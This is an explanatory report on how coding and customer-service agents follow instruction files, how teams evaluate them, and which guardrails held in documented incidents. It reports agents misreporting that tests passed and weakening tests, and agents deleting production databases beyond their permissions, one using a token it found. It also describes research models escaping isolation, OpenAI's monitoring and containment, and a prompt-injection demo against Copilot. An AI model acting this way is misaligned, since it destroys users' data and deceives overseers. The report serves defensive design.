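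Agents followed rules about implementation more often than rules about testing (63.6% against 49.2%). This was the only difference between kinds of rule that remained when Voria and colleagues required more commits per rule. Copilot averaged 66.0% and Claude Code 52.2%, but they worked in different repositories under different rules, so these averages don't fairly rank the agents.

### Rules that oppose a model's habits

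A commit can also follow a rule by coincidence. If a rule asks for descriptive function names and the model would have chosen them anyway, the rule made no difference. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) from ByteDance tried to distinguish following a rule from default behaviour. They gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with several user messages and 25 to 35 rules. To find out what models do by default, they also ran tasks on nine models with the rule left out. Where those runs were inconclusive, they relied on people's judgement of the default.

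The models followed 72.1% to 85.9% of the rules that applied, but only 66.1% to 78.6% of those that opposed the default. Every model did worse on these rules than overall, by an average of 5.8 percentage points. The gap between these rules and the rest is larger, roughly 12 points, because these rules account for about half of the verdicts and so lower the overall score.

The percentages are unreliable because a model helped to decide 86.8% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with another judge's on a small sample, the two agreed only 62% of the time. The direction of the gap is more reliable, since it also appeared in the verdicts that ordinary code produced without a model.

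Omissions made up 77% of failures, meaning that the model broke a rule that required an action or set a minimum, mainly because most of the rules were of that kind. Models broke 23.8% of those rules and 20.8% of the rules that forbade something or set a maximum, so prohibitions were about as hard to follow. In a smaller test on 40 cases outside programming, models' pass rates ranged from 65.8% to 84.8%. None of the other experiments here tested rules for work outside programming, such as customer service.

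The benchmark puts its rules in five places: the system prompt, tool descriptions, descriptions of skills (reusable guides to particular jobs), project files and user messages. Each rule stays in one place in the main test, so the results don't establish whether moving it would help agents follow it. A separate pilot with nine older models tested placement by putting two conflicting rules in different places, recording which one the agent followed, then swapping them. Rules in the system prompt, project file and user message tied for first, ahead of those in tool descriptions and then skill descriptions.

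This gives the bakery no reason to expect a rule to work better in the system prompt than in CLAUDE.md, though it might work worse in a tool description. But the evidence is limited, because the pilot used only four invented conflicts and three of the nine models didn't reproduce the order exactly. The pilot also measured which of two conflicting rules an agent follows, while a team usually wants to know how often an agent follows a rule when there is no conflict.

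### One rule in four wordings

Small changes in wording can matter more. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule, worded in different ways, to the end of real instruction files and ran agents on 86 tasks, three times for each wording. The rule required a particular comment under the first line of every Python function that the agent wrote or changed. Agents wouldn't add this comment without being told to, so compliance can't be a coincidence.

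| Wording, in brief | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark every function you write or change | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| The same, with the reason for the marker | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| If you write or change a function, mark it | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Never write or change a function without marking it | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

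A programmer would turn each of these sentences into the same automatic check, yet Sonnet 5's compliance varied by 54 points depending on the wording. The "if" version did worse than the two direct ones for every model except Qwen3-Coder-Next, which almost never complied. Adding a reason lowered Sonnet 5's compliance, raised gpt-oss-120b's and made no real difference to Opus 5's, so a team can't assume that the best wording for one model will suit another.

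A session counted as compliant only if the agent marked every function it had touched. An agent with a 95% chance of marking each function, independently of the others, would comply in only 77% of sessions with five functions. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence in each style, so some of the differences between styles may come from the particular sentences. The two open-weight models ran in a different harness from the Claude models, which may partly explain their low scores.

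Anthropic says agents follow longer rule files less closely and recommends fewer than 200 lines per file, but it gives no figures. Tsuchida and colleagues cite an experiment by McMillan in which the file's length, its structure and the rule's position made no difference to compliance. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that McMillan did find that compliance fell as an agent wrote more functions in a session. Session length may therefore affect compliance more than file length does.

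### Checks outside the model

If the model forgets a rule halfway through a session, a program can still check the result. In *ContextCov*, Sharma (2026) used models to turn the rules in an instruction file into such checks. Some intercept forbidden commands before they run. Others search the code for forbidden patterns or examine dependencies between parts of the program. For rules that code can't check, such as respecting the boundaries between components, a model judges whether the rule was followed, and violations produce only warnings.

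Sharma tested this on 300 SWE-bench tasks from 12 repositories, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. Every agent received the instruction file. One group received only that file, another also received criticism from a second model, and the third also received error messages from the checks. Agents in the last two groups could revise their work up to five times.

| Agent's feedback | Changes that passed all Sharma's checks | Changes the critic accepted | Tasks solved | Average time |
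|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the file | 67.0% | 29.2% | 53.0% | 328 s |
| Model critic | 50.3% | 50.3% | 52.3% | 461 s |
| Automatic checks | 88.3% | 30.1% | 57.3% | 422 s |

The 88.3% is less impressive than it looks because the same checks were used for feedback and scoring, and an agent that can revise its work until it passes a check should score well on it. Similarly, the critic approved most often of the changes it had helped to revise. The critic's two scores of 50.3% also both come with 151 acceptable changes and an average of 1.01 violations. This would be a surprising coincidence, and the same set of results may appear in both columns. The apparent finding that criticism from a model makes compliance worse is therefore doubtful.

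The share of tasks solved is better evidence because it comes from the benchmark's own tests. Agents with automatic checks solved 22 tasks that agents with only the file failed, and the reverse happened on nine. The chance to revise might explain some of this gain, but agents with the critic had the same number of attempts and solved no more tasks than agents with only the file.

Translating a rule into code can also introduce mistakes. Sharma ran the checks on the repositories' existing code, and human reviewers judged about 17% of a sample of the reported violations to be false alarms. The system also interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so an instruction to use one package manager blocks all others everywhere, even if the author meant it for one folder. The bakery's keyword branch similarly applied the wrong rule every time. Sharma had a model write the instruction files from each project's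 documentation and settings, and files written by developers may be vaguer and harder to translate.

### When an agent follows the wrong rule

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, by Dhuri (2026), an independent researcher, shows that following written rules can also make an agent's work worse. Dhuri wrote a 278-word rules file and tested four coding agents on small web applications with that file, with a neutral file of the same length, and with no file. With the rules file, Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

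Two of the rules conflicted on these tasks. The agent was supposed to do exactly what the task specified, but also to require an identifier with each request so that the server could recognise repeats. Codex added this requirement even though the tasks didn't include it, and the hidden tests, which didn't send the identifier, failed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests passed, though fewer than half of the hidden tests did. Its own tests had passed because it had written them for the version with the extra requirement.

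Codex passed every hidden test with the neutral file, so the extra text alone didn't cause the damage. But the damage came from only four repositories, and Dhuri had decided in advance that the task should take priority over standing rules when they conflicted. Someone who put the rules first might have scored the same code higher. The experiment couldn't show whether the file prevented bugs, because none of the agents produced any of the bugs Dhuri checked for, with or without it.

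Dhuri also gave three of the agents tasks that might lead them to do something forbidden. For most of these tasks, an ordinary program, the gate, stood between the agent and a simulated service and blocked and logged forbidden requests. Agents attempted such requests in five of 90 runs behind the gate, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked them all. With the neutral file and no gate, agents crossed a boundary in four of 60 runs.

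These numbers are too small to show whether the rules file reduced the attempts. Because of an error in the experiment's script, Dhuri also never tested the rules file alone on the tasks with a gate, so the study doesn't measure how much protection a file gives on its own. The paper's title is still right about the mechanism, because the gate blocked a request whether or not the model had followed the file.

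### Do instruction files improve the work?

A rules file may still be worth having even if agents don't follow it perfectly. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that complexity rose less in projects with AI configuration than in those without. Warnings from code analysis also rose less (14% against 24%), while duplicated code rose by about the same amount in both groups.

It is hard to attribute differences in quality to the configuration files, because only 3.8% of the configured projects in this comparison had committed any configuration before the month they adopted agents. Some teams may have written rules because quality was already falling, in which case the comparison understates the benefit. Projects with configuration were also more popular, with a median of 174 stars compared with 55 for those without, and may have used better models.

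Studies seem to conflict on whether instruction files make agents cheaper to run. Voria and colleagues describe two. In one, by Lulla and colleagues, an AGENTS.md file was associated with 28.6% less running time and 16.6% fewer tokens. In the other, by Gloaguen and colleagues, instruction files raised costs by about 20%. Agents in that second study solved slightly fewer tasks with files written by a model and slightly more with files written by developers.

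Both findings about cost could be right. A file that names the test command can save the agent a search, while one that demands extra checks adds work. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used tools far more often when the file named them, which would fit either effect. These results don't directly support either explanation, but a team can measure the cost of its own file by running a few tasks with and without it.

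Cai and colleagues measured compliance with written rules in projects built with AI code editors, checking the five commits before and after each of 160 rule changes. Average compliance rose from 49% before a change to 72% after it. The 49% is how often code already met a rule that had not yet been written or had been written differently. Compliance was highest, at 76%, in the commit that changed the rule, perhaps because developers were working on the relevant code at the time, and fell to about 65% within five commits. The study had no comparison group, so the rule changes may have caused only part of the rise.

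### Whether teams keep adding rules

Anthropic advises developers to add to CLAUDE.md when Claude makes the same mistake a second time. A model can apply a written rule to cases its author didn't foresee, which is an advantage over the bakery's keyword branch. But if every mistake adds another rule, the file may end up with rules that conflict, as Dhuri's did.

Of the 99 developers Cai and colleagues surveyed, 78% said they changed rules to correct the AI's errors, and 48% said they built up their rules by adding one when the AI made a mistake. In the projects' histories, however, only 32 of 504 changes (6%) were clearly corrections. More than half of the changes extended the rules to new parts of the project or supplied background knowledge.

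Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to people's tendency to remember frustrating episodes. A simpler explanation is that the survey figure is a share of developers and the history figure is a share of changes, so most developers could make an occasional correction while corrections remained a small share of all changes. A commit also may not mention the error that prompted it. For example, if an agent ignores the function for baking days and a developer writes down where to find it, the change looks like background knowledge rather than a correction.

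Of the 32 corrections developers made, 22 added a rule, seven edited an existing rule and three deleted one. Only nine of the 504 changes were meant to remove obsolete or redundant rules. The files in these projects therefore tended to grow, though Cai and colleagues didn't test whether growth made agents less likely to follow the rules.

Many other teams rarely change their configuration files. In the company repositories that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied, 74% never changed after the first commit. Cai and colleagues selected projects explicitly built with AI editors, and the developers of those projects probably pay more attention to their rules. A rule that nobody revisits can mislead an agent, for example by directing it to a function that the team has since replaced.

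### Which rules should become code

Written rules work best for giving an agent information. An agent that knows where the baking-day function is will probably use it, and if it overlooks the sentence once, it will only write some duplicate code for a reviewer to catch. Prose also suits rules that depend on judgement, since a program can't apply them. A rule is best enforced in code when a program can recognise a violation and even a rare violation would do serious harm. An agent that follows a written rule in 95% of sessions will still break it in about ten sessions out of 200.

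| Rule in the bakery's project | Where to put it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The function for baking days is in the calendar module | Instruction file | Saves a search, and an occasional lapse does little harm |
| Write error messages that a customer can understand | Instruction file, then review | Depends on judgement |
| Indent code with four spaces | Automatic formatter | A program can do it perfectly |
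| Run all the tests before finishing | Hook | The harness can run them itself |
| Never edit the generated price list | Permission setting | The file's name is enough to identify a violation |

Cai and colleagues likewise recommend leaving formatting to existing tools and using the instruction file for business logic and architecture. They also recommend rules with an explicit trigger, such as updating a document whenever certain files change. Tsuchida and colleagues' results suggest that conditional wording may weaken such rules. A hook avoids this problem because it can check which files have changed and return an error if the document hasn't been updated.

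Neither method is enough on its own for some rules. "Never change a test just to make it pass" depends on the reason for the change, and a program can't reliably distinguish a weakened test from a corrected one. But it can detect that a test has changed and flag the change for a person to review before anyone merges the work. The written rule makes weakened tests less common, and the check catches cases where the model didn't follow it.

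The bakery's refund agent has more rules of this kind. An instruction such as "apologise without promising compensation" has to stay in prose because the agent can phrase a promise in countless ways. The bakery therefore needs evals to measure how often the model follows it.

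## How teams build and test agents in practice

Few companies publish details of how they build their agents, so *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and 306 survey responses from people who build agents, all collected between April and November 2025. Of the survey responses, 86 described agents in live or pilot use. The interviewed teams' agents do work such as preparing insurance approvals for clinicians and diagnosing failures in online services.

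### Short runs and human checks

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| 68% of agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 60 survey responses |
| 74% of agents have people checking their output | 31 survey responses |
| 70% of teams use models without further training | 14 of 20 interviews |
| 75% of teams have no formal benchmark | 15 of 20 interviews |

(Survey questions were optional, so the number of answers varies.)

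Nearly half of the agents (47%) take fewer than five steps before a person intervenes. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the team had set the order of the work in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each stage but can't change the order. Just one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox, an environment where mistakes can't affect the live system.

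Most teams adapt a model by writing instructions for it. Half of the surveyed agents have instructions of under 500 tokens, but 12% have more than 10,000. The interviews suggest that long instructions often build up as teams add exceptions and guardrails.

The 74% figure is the share of respondents who use human evaluation. Respondents could choose several methods, so the figure doesn't support Pan and colleagues' summary that teams depend "primarily" on human evaluation. 52% use a model as a judge, and 42% use rules in code. All the interviewed teams that use a judging model also have people review its work. In two of these teams, experts check the answers that the model judges with low confidence, plus a random sample of the rest.

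Teams without a formal benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected results, tested their agents by comparing versions on live users, collecting feedback and monitoring the agents in use. Building a benchmark can take months of collecting and labelling data. Teams with coding agents could check their agents' work more easily because they could compile the code and run its tests, which is consistent with Haldar's argument. The insurance team may learn of a mistake only when someone loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.

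These percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole industry. The researchers found participants largely through their own networks and events, and the interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. Even if the sample of 31 had been random, the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The study also can't show that short runs and human checks make agents succeed, because it didn't compare successful projects with failed ones. Pan and colleagues recommend treating the results as evidence of how builders approach the work.

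### More permissions by mid-2026

A later survey by Notion, Amplify and Vercel collected 1,053 responses in May and June 2026. Among respondents who use agents, 90% said the agents could write data, up from 52% a year earlier. Of these respondents, 65% keep a person involved, 25% give their agents full autonomy, and 10% allow them only to read. Prompting is still the most common way to adapt a model (80%), but 26% of respondents fine-tune models, meaning they train them further on examples of their own.

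This survey doesn't directly update the ten-step figure, because it measured what agents are permitted to do, not how long they run. An agent with full permissions could still finish in five steps. Notion and Vercel sell products that use or support agents, Amplify invests in technology companies, and nearly a quarter of the respondents were founders or chief technology officers, so the respondents may favor autonomy more than most companies do.

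Formal testing may also be more common than the 20 interviews suggest. In LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey of 1,340 people in late 2025, 52% said their organisations ran evals on test sets before release. Among those with agents in live use, 23% ran no evals at all. However, LangChain sells an eval product, and its respondents may have counted any set of test cases, whereas Pan and colleagues counted only sets with expected results.

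### An eval for one late cake

Suppose the bakery refunds half the price of any cake that arrives more than a day late, and wants to know whether its refund agent applies this policy correctly.

The eval starts from a small test database. In it, a customer has ordered a $48 cake that was due on Saturday but arrived on Monday, and a $6 loaf that arrived on time. She has had no refunds. The eval also fixes today's date, because the agent may need it to find the right order and dates are easy to get wrong. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested models as support agents for a simulated computer-parts shop. One model searched for orders from 2024 although its instructions gave the date as September 2025.

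A second model plays the customer. Its instructions describe an annoyed woman who wants a full refund but will accept half if the agent explains the policy. She gives the order number only if the agent asks for it. The model playing her can't see the database, so it has only the information a customer would have.

The harness records every tool call during the conversation. In a good run, the agent might confirm the customer's identity, look up her order, check for earlier refunds and pay $24. The eval should require the identity check to come before the payment, but it shouldn't require this exact sequence, since the agent could sensibly check for refunds first.

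After the conversation, a short program checks that the only change to the database is a $24 refund for the cake. This catches an agent that promises a refund but never pays it. The program can't assess the wording of the reply, so a judging model reads the conversation against written criteria, such as whether the agent explained why the refund was only half. Ritchie and colleagues used a judging model with detailed criteria written by people. The bakery should also have someone read a sample of the judge's verdicts.

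The bakery then resets the database and runs the scenario again, perhaps 20 times in all. Suppose 17 runs pass. In two of the three failures, the customer said the cake was "a bit late" and the agent refused a refund without checking the delivery date. In the third, the agent promised $24 but didn't call the refund tool. The bakery has to read the logs to find these two faults, because the score alone wouldn't reveal them. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a team whose users complained that an agent missed readily available information. The team couldn't tell whether the cause was poor searches, a bad choice of sources or failing tools until it recorded what the agent did in live use.

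The bakery also needs scenarios in which the correct refund is zero. Otherwise, an agent that refunds half the price to everyone who complains would get a perfect score.

### Where unit tests still apply

Unlike a unit test, the cake eval runs the whole agent, costs money for each conversation and produces a success rate. But much of the system still needs unit tests, including the eval's grading program.

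| Question about the refund agent | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is half of $48.50 calculated as $24.25? | Unit test | Exact answer, no model involved |
| Does the grading program reject a run that also refunded the loaf? | Unit test | The developer can supply a wrong database on purpose |
| Does resetting the database remove the last run's refund? | Unit test | A leftover refund would spoil every later run |
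| Does the agent check the date when a customer says "a bit late"? | Eval | Depends on how the model interprets the words |
| Does the agent explain the policy without promising more? | Eval | Many different replies would be acceptable |

Developers can also unit-test the harness by replacing the model with a script that always requests the same tools. For example, the script could request a refund while a simulated payment service times out, and the test would check whether the harness reports the error correctly. An eval would reach this situation only if the model happened to request the refund, and it would then be harder to tell whether the harness or the model caused a failure.

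*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, which covers 157 open-source agent projects, reports that their tests mostly check basic functions and rarely cover boundary cases or failures across several tool calls.

### Why a better model can break a working agent

The bakery needs to repeat the cake eval whenever it changes the model, even if the code hasn't changed. According to Pan and colleagues, an agent's prompts, harness and evals become fitted to the behaviour of one model. One team they interviewed had to keep older models running alongside new ones because an upgrade can break its agents' workflows.

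Suppose the bakery's original model always asked customers to confirm before it paid a refund. Nobody put this in the instructions because the model did it anyway. A newer model, better at finishing tasks without help, pays at once, and a customer who wanted a replacement cake gets $24 instead. The instructions may also include a rule such as "NEVER refund without proof", added because the old model accepted every claim. The newer model applies the rule literally and demands a photograph from a customer whose late delivery is already recorded in the database.

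The new model could make both mistakes even if it is more capable in general. Tsuchida and colleagues found that models can respond quite differently to the same text.

An improved average can hide this kind of damage. If the old model passes 90 of 100 scenarios and the new one passes 94, the new model may have fixed nine and broken five. The bakery should compare the results scenario by scenario, because the five it broke might involve the most common complaints. Few of the interviewed teams fine-tuned their models, partly because they would have to repeat the training for each new version.

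Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* suggests that many companies keep using old models. It draws on records from more than a thousand customers of Datadog, which sells monitoring software. In March 2026, 22% of these customers still used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 19% used Claude Sonnet 4.5, although its successor was available. The records don't show why, but some teams may be avoiding a risky upgrade and others may not have got round to it.

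### Whether reliability has risen with capability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure reliability separately from the average success rate. It draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers also ask how a system fails and how bad the consequences are.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers measured it |
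|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Behaving the same way each time | Run each task five times and compare the results, the actions taken and the cost |
| Robustness | Coping with small changes | Make tools fail, change data formats or reword the request, then divide the success rate by the normal one |
| Predictability | Recognising likely failure | Ask the agent how confident it is after each task and compare this with the outcome |
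| Safety | Limiting harm | Have a judging model identify broken rules and rate their severity |

Each dimension combines several of the twelve metrics. A task's score for consistency of results is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Zero successes also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. A high score is therefore useful to the bakery only if the success rate is also high.

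The predictability score is harder to separate from capability. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference, across tasks, between the agent's confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always reports complete confidence gets a score equal to its success rate, so it can look more predictable just by succeeding more often.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its violations. If an agent breaks a rule in 10% of tasks with an average severity of 0.5, it scores 0.95. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

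They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks because those contained errors, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. With those tasks included, agents looked more overconfident, partly because the benchmark marked some correct work as wrong. The bakery could draw similarly false conclusions if the expected refund in its eval were wrong.

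Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy improved much more. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled tool failures and format changes well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded the request.

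Recent models did improve on some dimensions. Their confidence matched their success rates better, and they broke fewer rules in customer service, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. But on GAIA they became no better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong, and a team would need that information to decide when to call a person.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may also contribute, since a weak model scores well if it fails the same task every time.

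The study used one harness for each benchmark and only 26 customer-service tasks, and its models predate the strongest ones now available. A more recent test also found a gap between occasional and consistent success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on every repeated run, these five averaged 86%, and the best reached 92%.

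The drop shows that even leading models don't reliably repeat their successes. It isn't a failure rate for easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the groups from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter less for a refund agent that handles only text. The questions also need a single answer and no tools, so the result doesn't show how often an agent would complete a refund. Across the 18 models, the gap between solving a group at least once and solving it every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points, so a cheaper model could be a much worse choice than its single-try score suggests.

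### Whether the limits on autonomy will last

Pan and colleagues think teams may deliberately keep humans involved even as models improve. Ritchie and colleagues, who work for the data company Surge AI, argue that the ten-step limits reflect how weak the models were. In their tests from late 2025, the best model, GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of 150 customer-support tasks.

That failure rate is a good reason not to leave such an agent unsupervised, but a step limit wouldn't have prevented some of the typical failures. The stronger models mostly used the tools correctly but missed things a person would infer. For example, when GPT-5 had to find support tickets that were really about returns, it missed one from a customer who wanted a refund and mentioned that the package had arrived. A model can make that mistake in one step, so the study supports human review more than short runs.

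Some builders describe the limits they place on agents as temporary. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) presents a system in which one agent proposes equations for how a material behaves and another inspects them. The proposing agent can't skip the inspection, because without it even Claude Opus 4.7 produced physically invalid proposals about one time in ten. The builders chose this arrangement to suit current models and don't recommend it for every system. The rise in write permissions by mid-2026 also suggests that teams relax some limits as models improve, although competition could also lead teams to relax them.

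Other limits depend less on how good the model is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an argument that designers can choose an agent's autonomy independently of its capability. The bakery might require a manager to approve large refunds even from an excellent clerk, because mistakes are expensive and somebody has to be accountable for them. Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful to a clerk who checks its work, but unacceptable when it issues refunds on its own.

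Independent checks are also useful when an agent can influence its own score. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a company's system of agents that repaired automated tests. The system appeared to succeed with seven of ten groups of tests, but in two of those seven, the agents had weakened or deleted the checks. A better model might do this less often, but to find out whether it did, the company would still need a check that the agents couldn't change.

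Teams will probably raise a general limit of ten steps as models make fewer mistakes and recover from more of them. Requiring approval for expensive or irreversible actions is more likely to last, because each mistake does just as much damage even if mistakes become rarer. Whether people still need to check every answer may depend more on testing than on the model. Without a good eval, a team has few other ways to learn how often its agent is wrong, however capable the model is.

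## Reports of failures, and guardrails built into the design

An eval measures how an agent handles situations its builders thought of. Reports of failures describe some situations they didn't think of. Many builders conclude from these reports that guardrails have to be part of an agent's design, because a guardrail added after a failure comes too late to prevent it. A few well-documented cases can test that conclusion. In each, an agent had far more authority than its task required.

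### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a platform whose coding agent builds applications. He had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that it still deleted the production database, which held live records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction. The agent was working on a development version of the application but could also write to the production database.

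The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't restore the data. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and The Stack quotes Replit's documentation describing a rollback that covered database changes. The agent also wrote that it had panicked. A model's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence of the cause, because the model generates it like any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback.

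Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation deals with the cause most directly, because an agent that can't reach the live database can't delete it, however it interprets an instruction.

The other case, from April 2026, involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential problem. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. The volume held the production database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds.

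The agent had written rules against running destructive commands unless the user asked. But it had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it gave access to everything in the company's account at Railway, which hosted the database. Railway's API, the interface for programs, carried out the deletion immediately, although the same deletion could be undone for 48 hours if made in Railway's dashboard.

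The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the missing data. But Railway kept disaster backups elsewhere, and it restored the data about 30 minutes after its chief executive contacted Crane, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

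Crane complained that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the broadest was the easiest to create. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens he describes were limited to a workspace, project or environment, not to particular actions. A token limited to PocketOS's live project might still have been able to delete the data. Railway offered more detailed permissions, but through a separate login system meant for other companies' apps.

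Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions through the API as well, and it also delays deleting the backups. Like Replit's separation of databases, this fix came after a failure, but unlike the bakery's keyword branch, it protects the data regardless of who requests the deletion or why. Whether a guardrail covers the whole class of failure therefore matters more than when a team adds it. Still, neither company needed an accident to learn about these protections. Engineers were separating test systems from live ones long before coding agents existed, and Railway had already built the delay into its dashboard.

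*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes a similar case from February 2026. A coding agent moving DataTalks.Club's systems ran a command that deleted the production database and its automatic backups. Amazon, which hosted the database, recovered the data a day later from an internal copy. In all three cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data survived because of something the agent couldn't reach.

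### Why reports don't give failure rates

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files. Where the reports showed whether the data could be recovered, 40% of the losses were partly or wholly permanent. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classified about 550 incidents involving coding agents and found data loss in 31.1% of them.

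Neither figure is a failure rate. Suppose agents fail 1,000 times and lose data in 20 of those failures. If people report half of the failures that lose data and 2% of the others, there will be about 30 reports, and a third of them will involve lost data, although only 2% of all the failures did. Even if a team knew the true share, it couldn't work out how often to expect a failure, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong.

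Near misses are rarely reported. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had switched off their agents' requests for approval because the interruptions slowed them down. Two of the agents deleted tables from production databases. The company didn't treat the deletions as incidents because the tables were temporary and the developers had meant to replace them. But nothing in the system would have stopped an agent from deleting an important table.

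Some collections also include attacks that researchers have only demonstrated. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which has 487 records, keeps these apart from cases of actual harm. For example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but the registry doesn't count this as harm because nobody documented an affected customer.

Individual records can also be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry labelled as AI-generated, wrongly describes Lemkin's data loss as permanent. Case reports can still show that a failure is possible and which permission allowed it. They are much less useful for comparing guardrails, because the news rarely covers agents that stop when they reach a limit.

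### Salesforce's growing prompt

A team can also learn about design from failures that harm nobody. In *How to Build Reliable AI Agents*, Sharma and Hegde describe an agent at Salesforce that was supposed to reduce wasted computing capacity. The company's programs run in packages called containers, 86% of which used less than a fifth of their reserved processor capacity. The agent had to find the setting that reserved the capacity and propose a lower value. But a service could have several such settings in different files, some overriding others, and even experienced engineers often had to investigate which one applied.

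The first version gave a model the files, usage data and instructions. It worked well on simple projects, but each time a project had an unfamiliar file layout, the team added more instructions, examples and exceptions, until the prompt resembled "software written in English". The prompt became harder to maintain but not much more reliable.

The team then divided the work among several agents, which explored the files, planned the savings, wrote the changes and checked them. It also tried using better models and adding more agents as reviewers. The same files and data could still produce different plans on different runs.

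In the redesigned system, an agent works out which settings apply and returns them in a structured form. An ordinary optimisation program, which always gives the same output for the same input, then calculates the new values, balancing lower waste against simpler settings. Another agent edits the files and opens a pull request, which must pass builds, validation scripts and other automatic checks. The team also shortened each model's input by loading some instructions only when a task needs them.

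Sharma and Hegde say that these changes greatly improved reliability, but they give no figures from before or after. Several parts changed at once, so it is also unclear which helped most. One case is not enough to support their conclusion that most agent failures are failures of architecture. A model still has to determine which setting controls the live service, which was the original difficulty. If it chooses a setting that another file overrides, the project may build without errors even though the change saves nothing.

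The case better supports the narrower claim that adding instructions didn't make a model calculate consistently, and that a program available all along could have done the calculation exactly.

### OpenAI rebuilds its limits

In July 2026, OpenAI research models that were supposed to be isolated during a security evaluation got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's first response. OpenAI isolated risky work more strongly, reduced the permissions that programs held permanently, and arranged its networks so that one compromised part would not be enough to reach the internet. It also expanded its automatic monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors.

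Despite these changes, another research model gained limited internet access in September, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out separate protections for research, use by staff and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it can't yet depend on training alone to prevent harm. Frontier models train without an internet connection. A central system can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if that system fails.

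A stop that fast would have made only a small difference in September. Monitoring detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two more hours to stop the work. Most of the delay came from people deciding what to do. OpenAI's experience supports building limits into a system, but it also shows that a company can build them carefully and still have to learn from the next incident.

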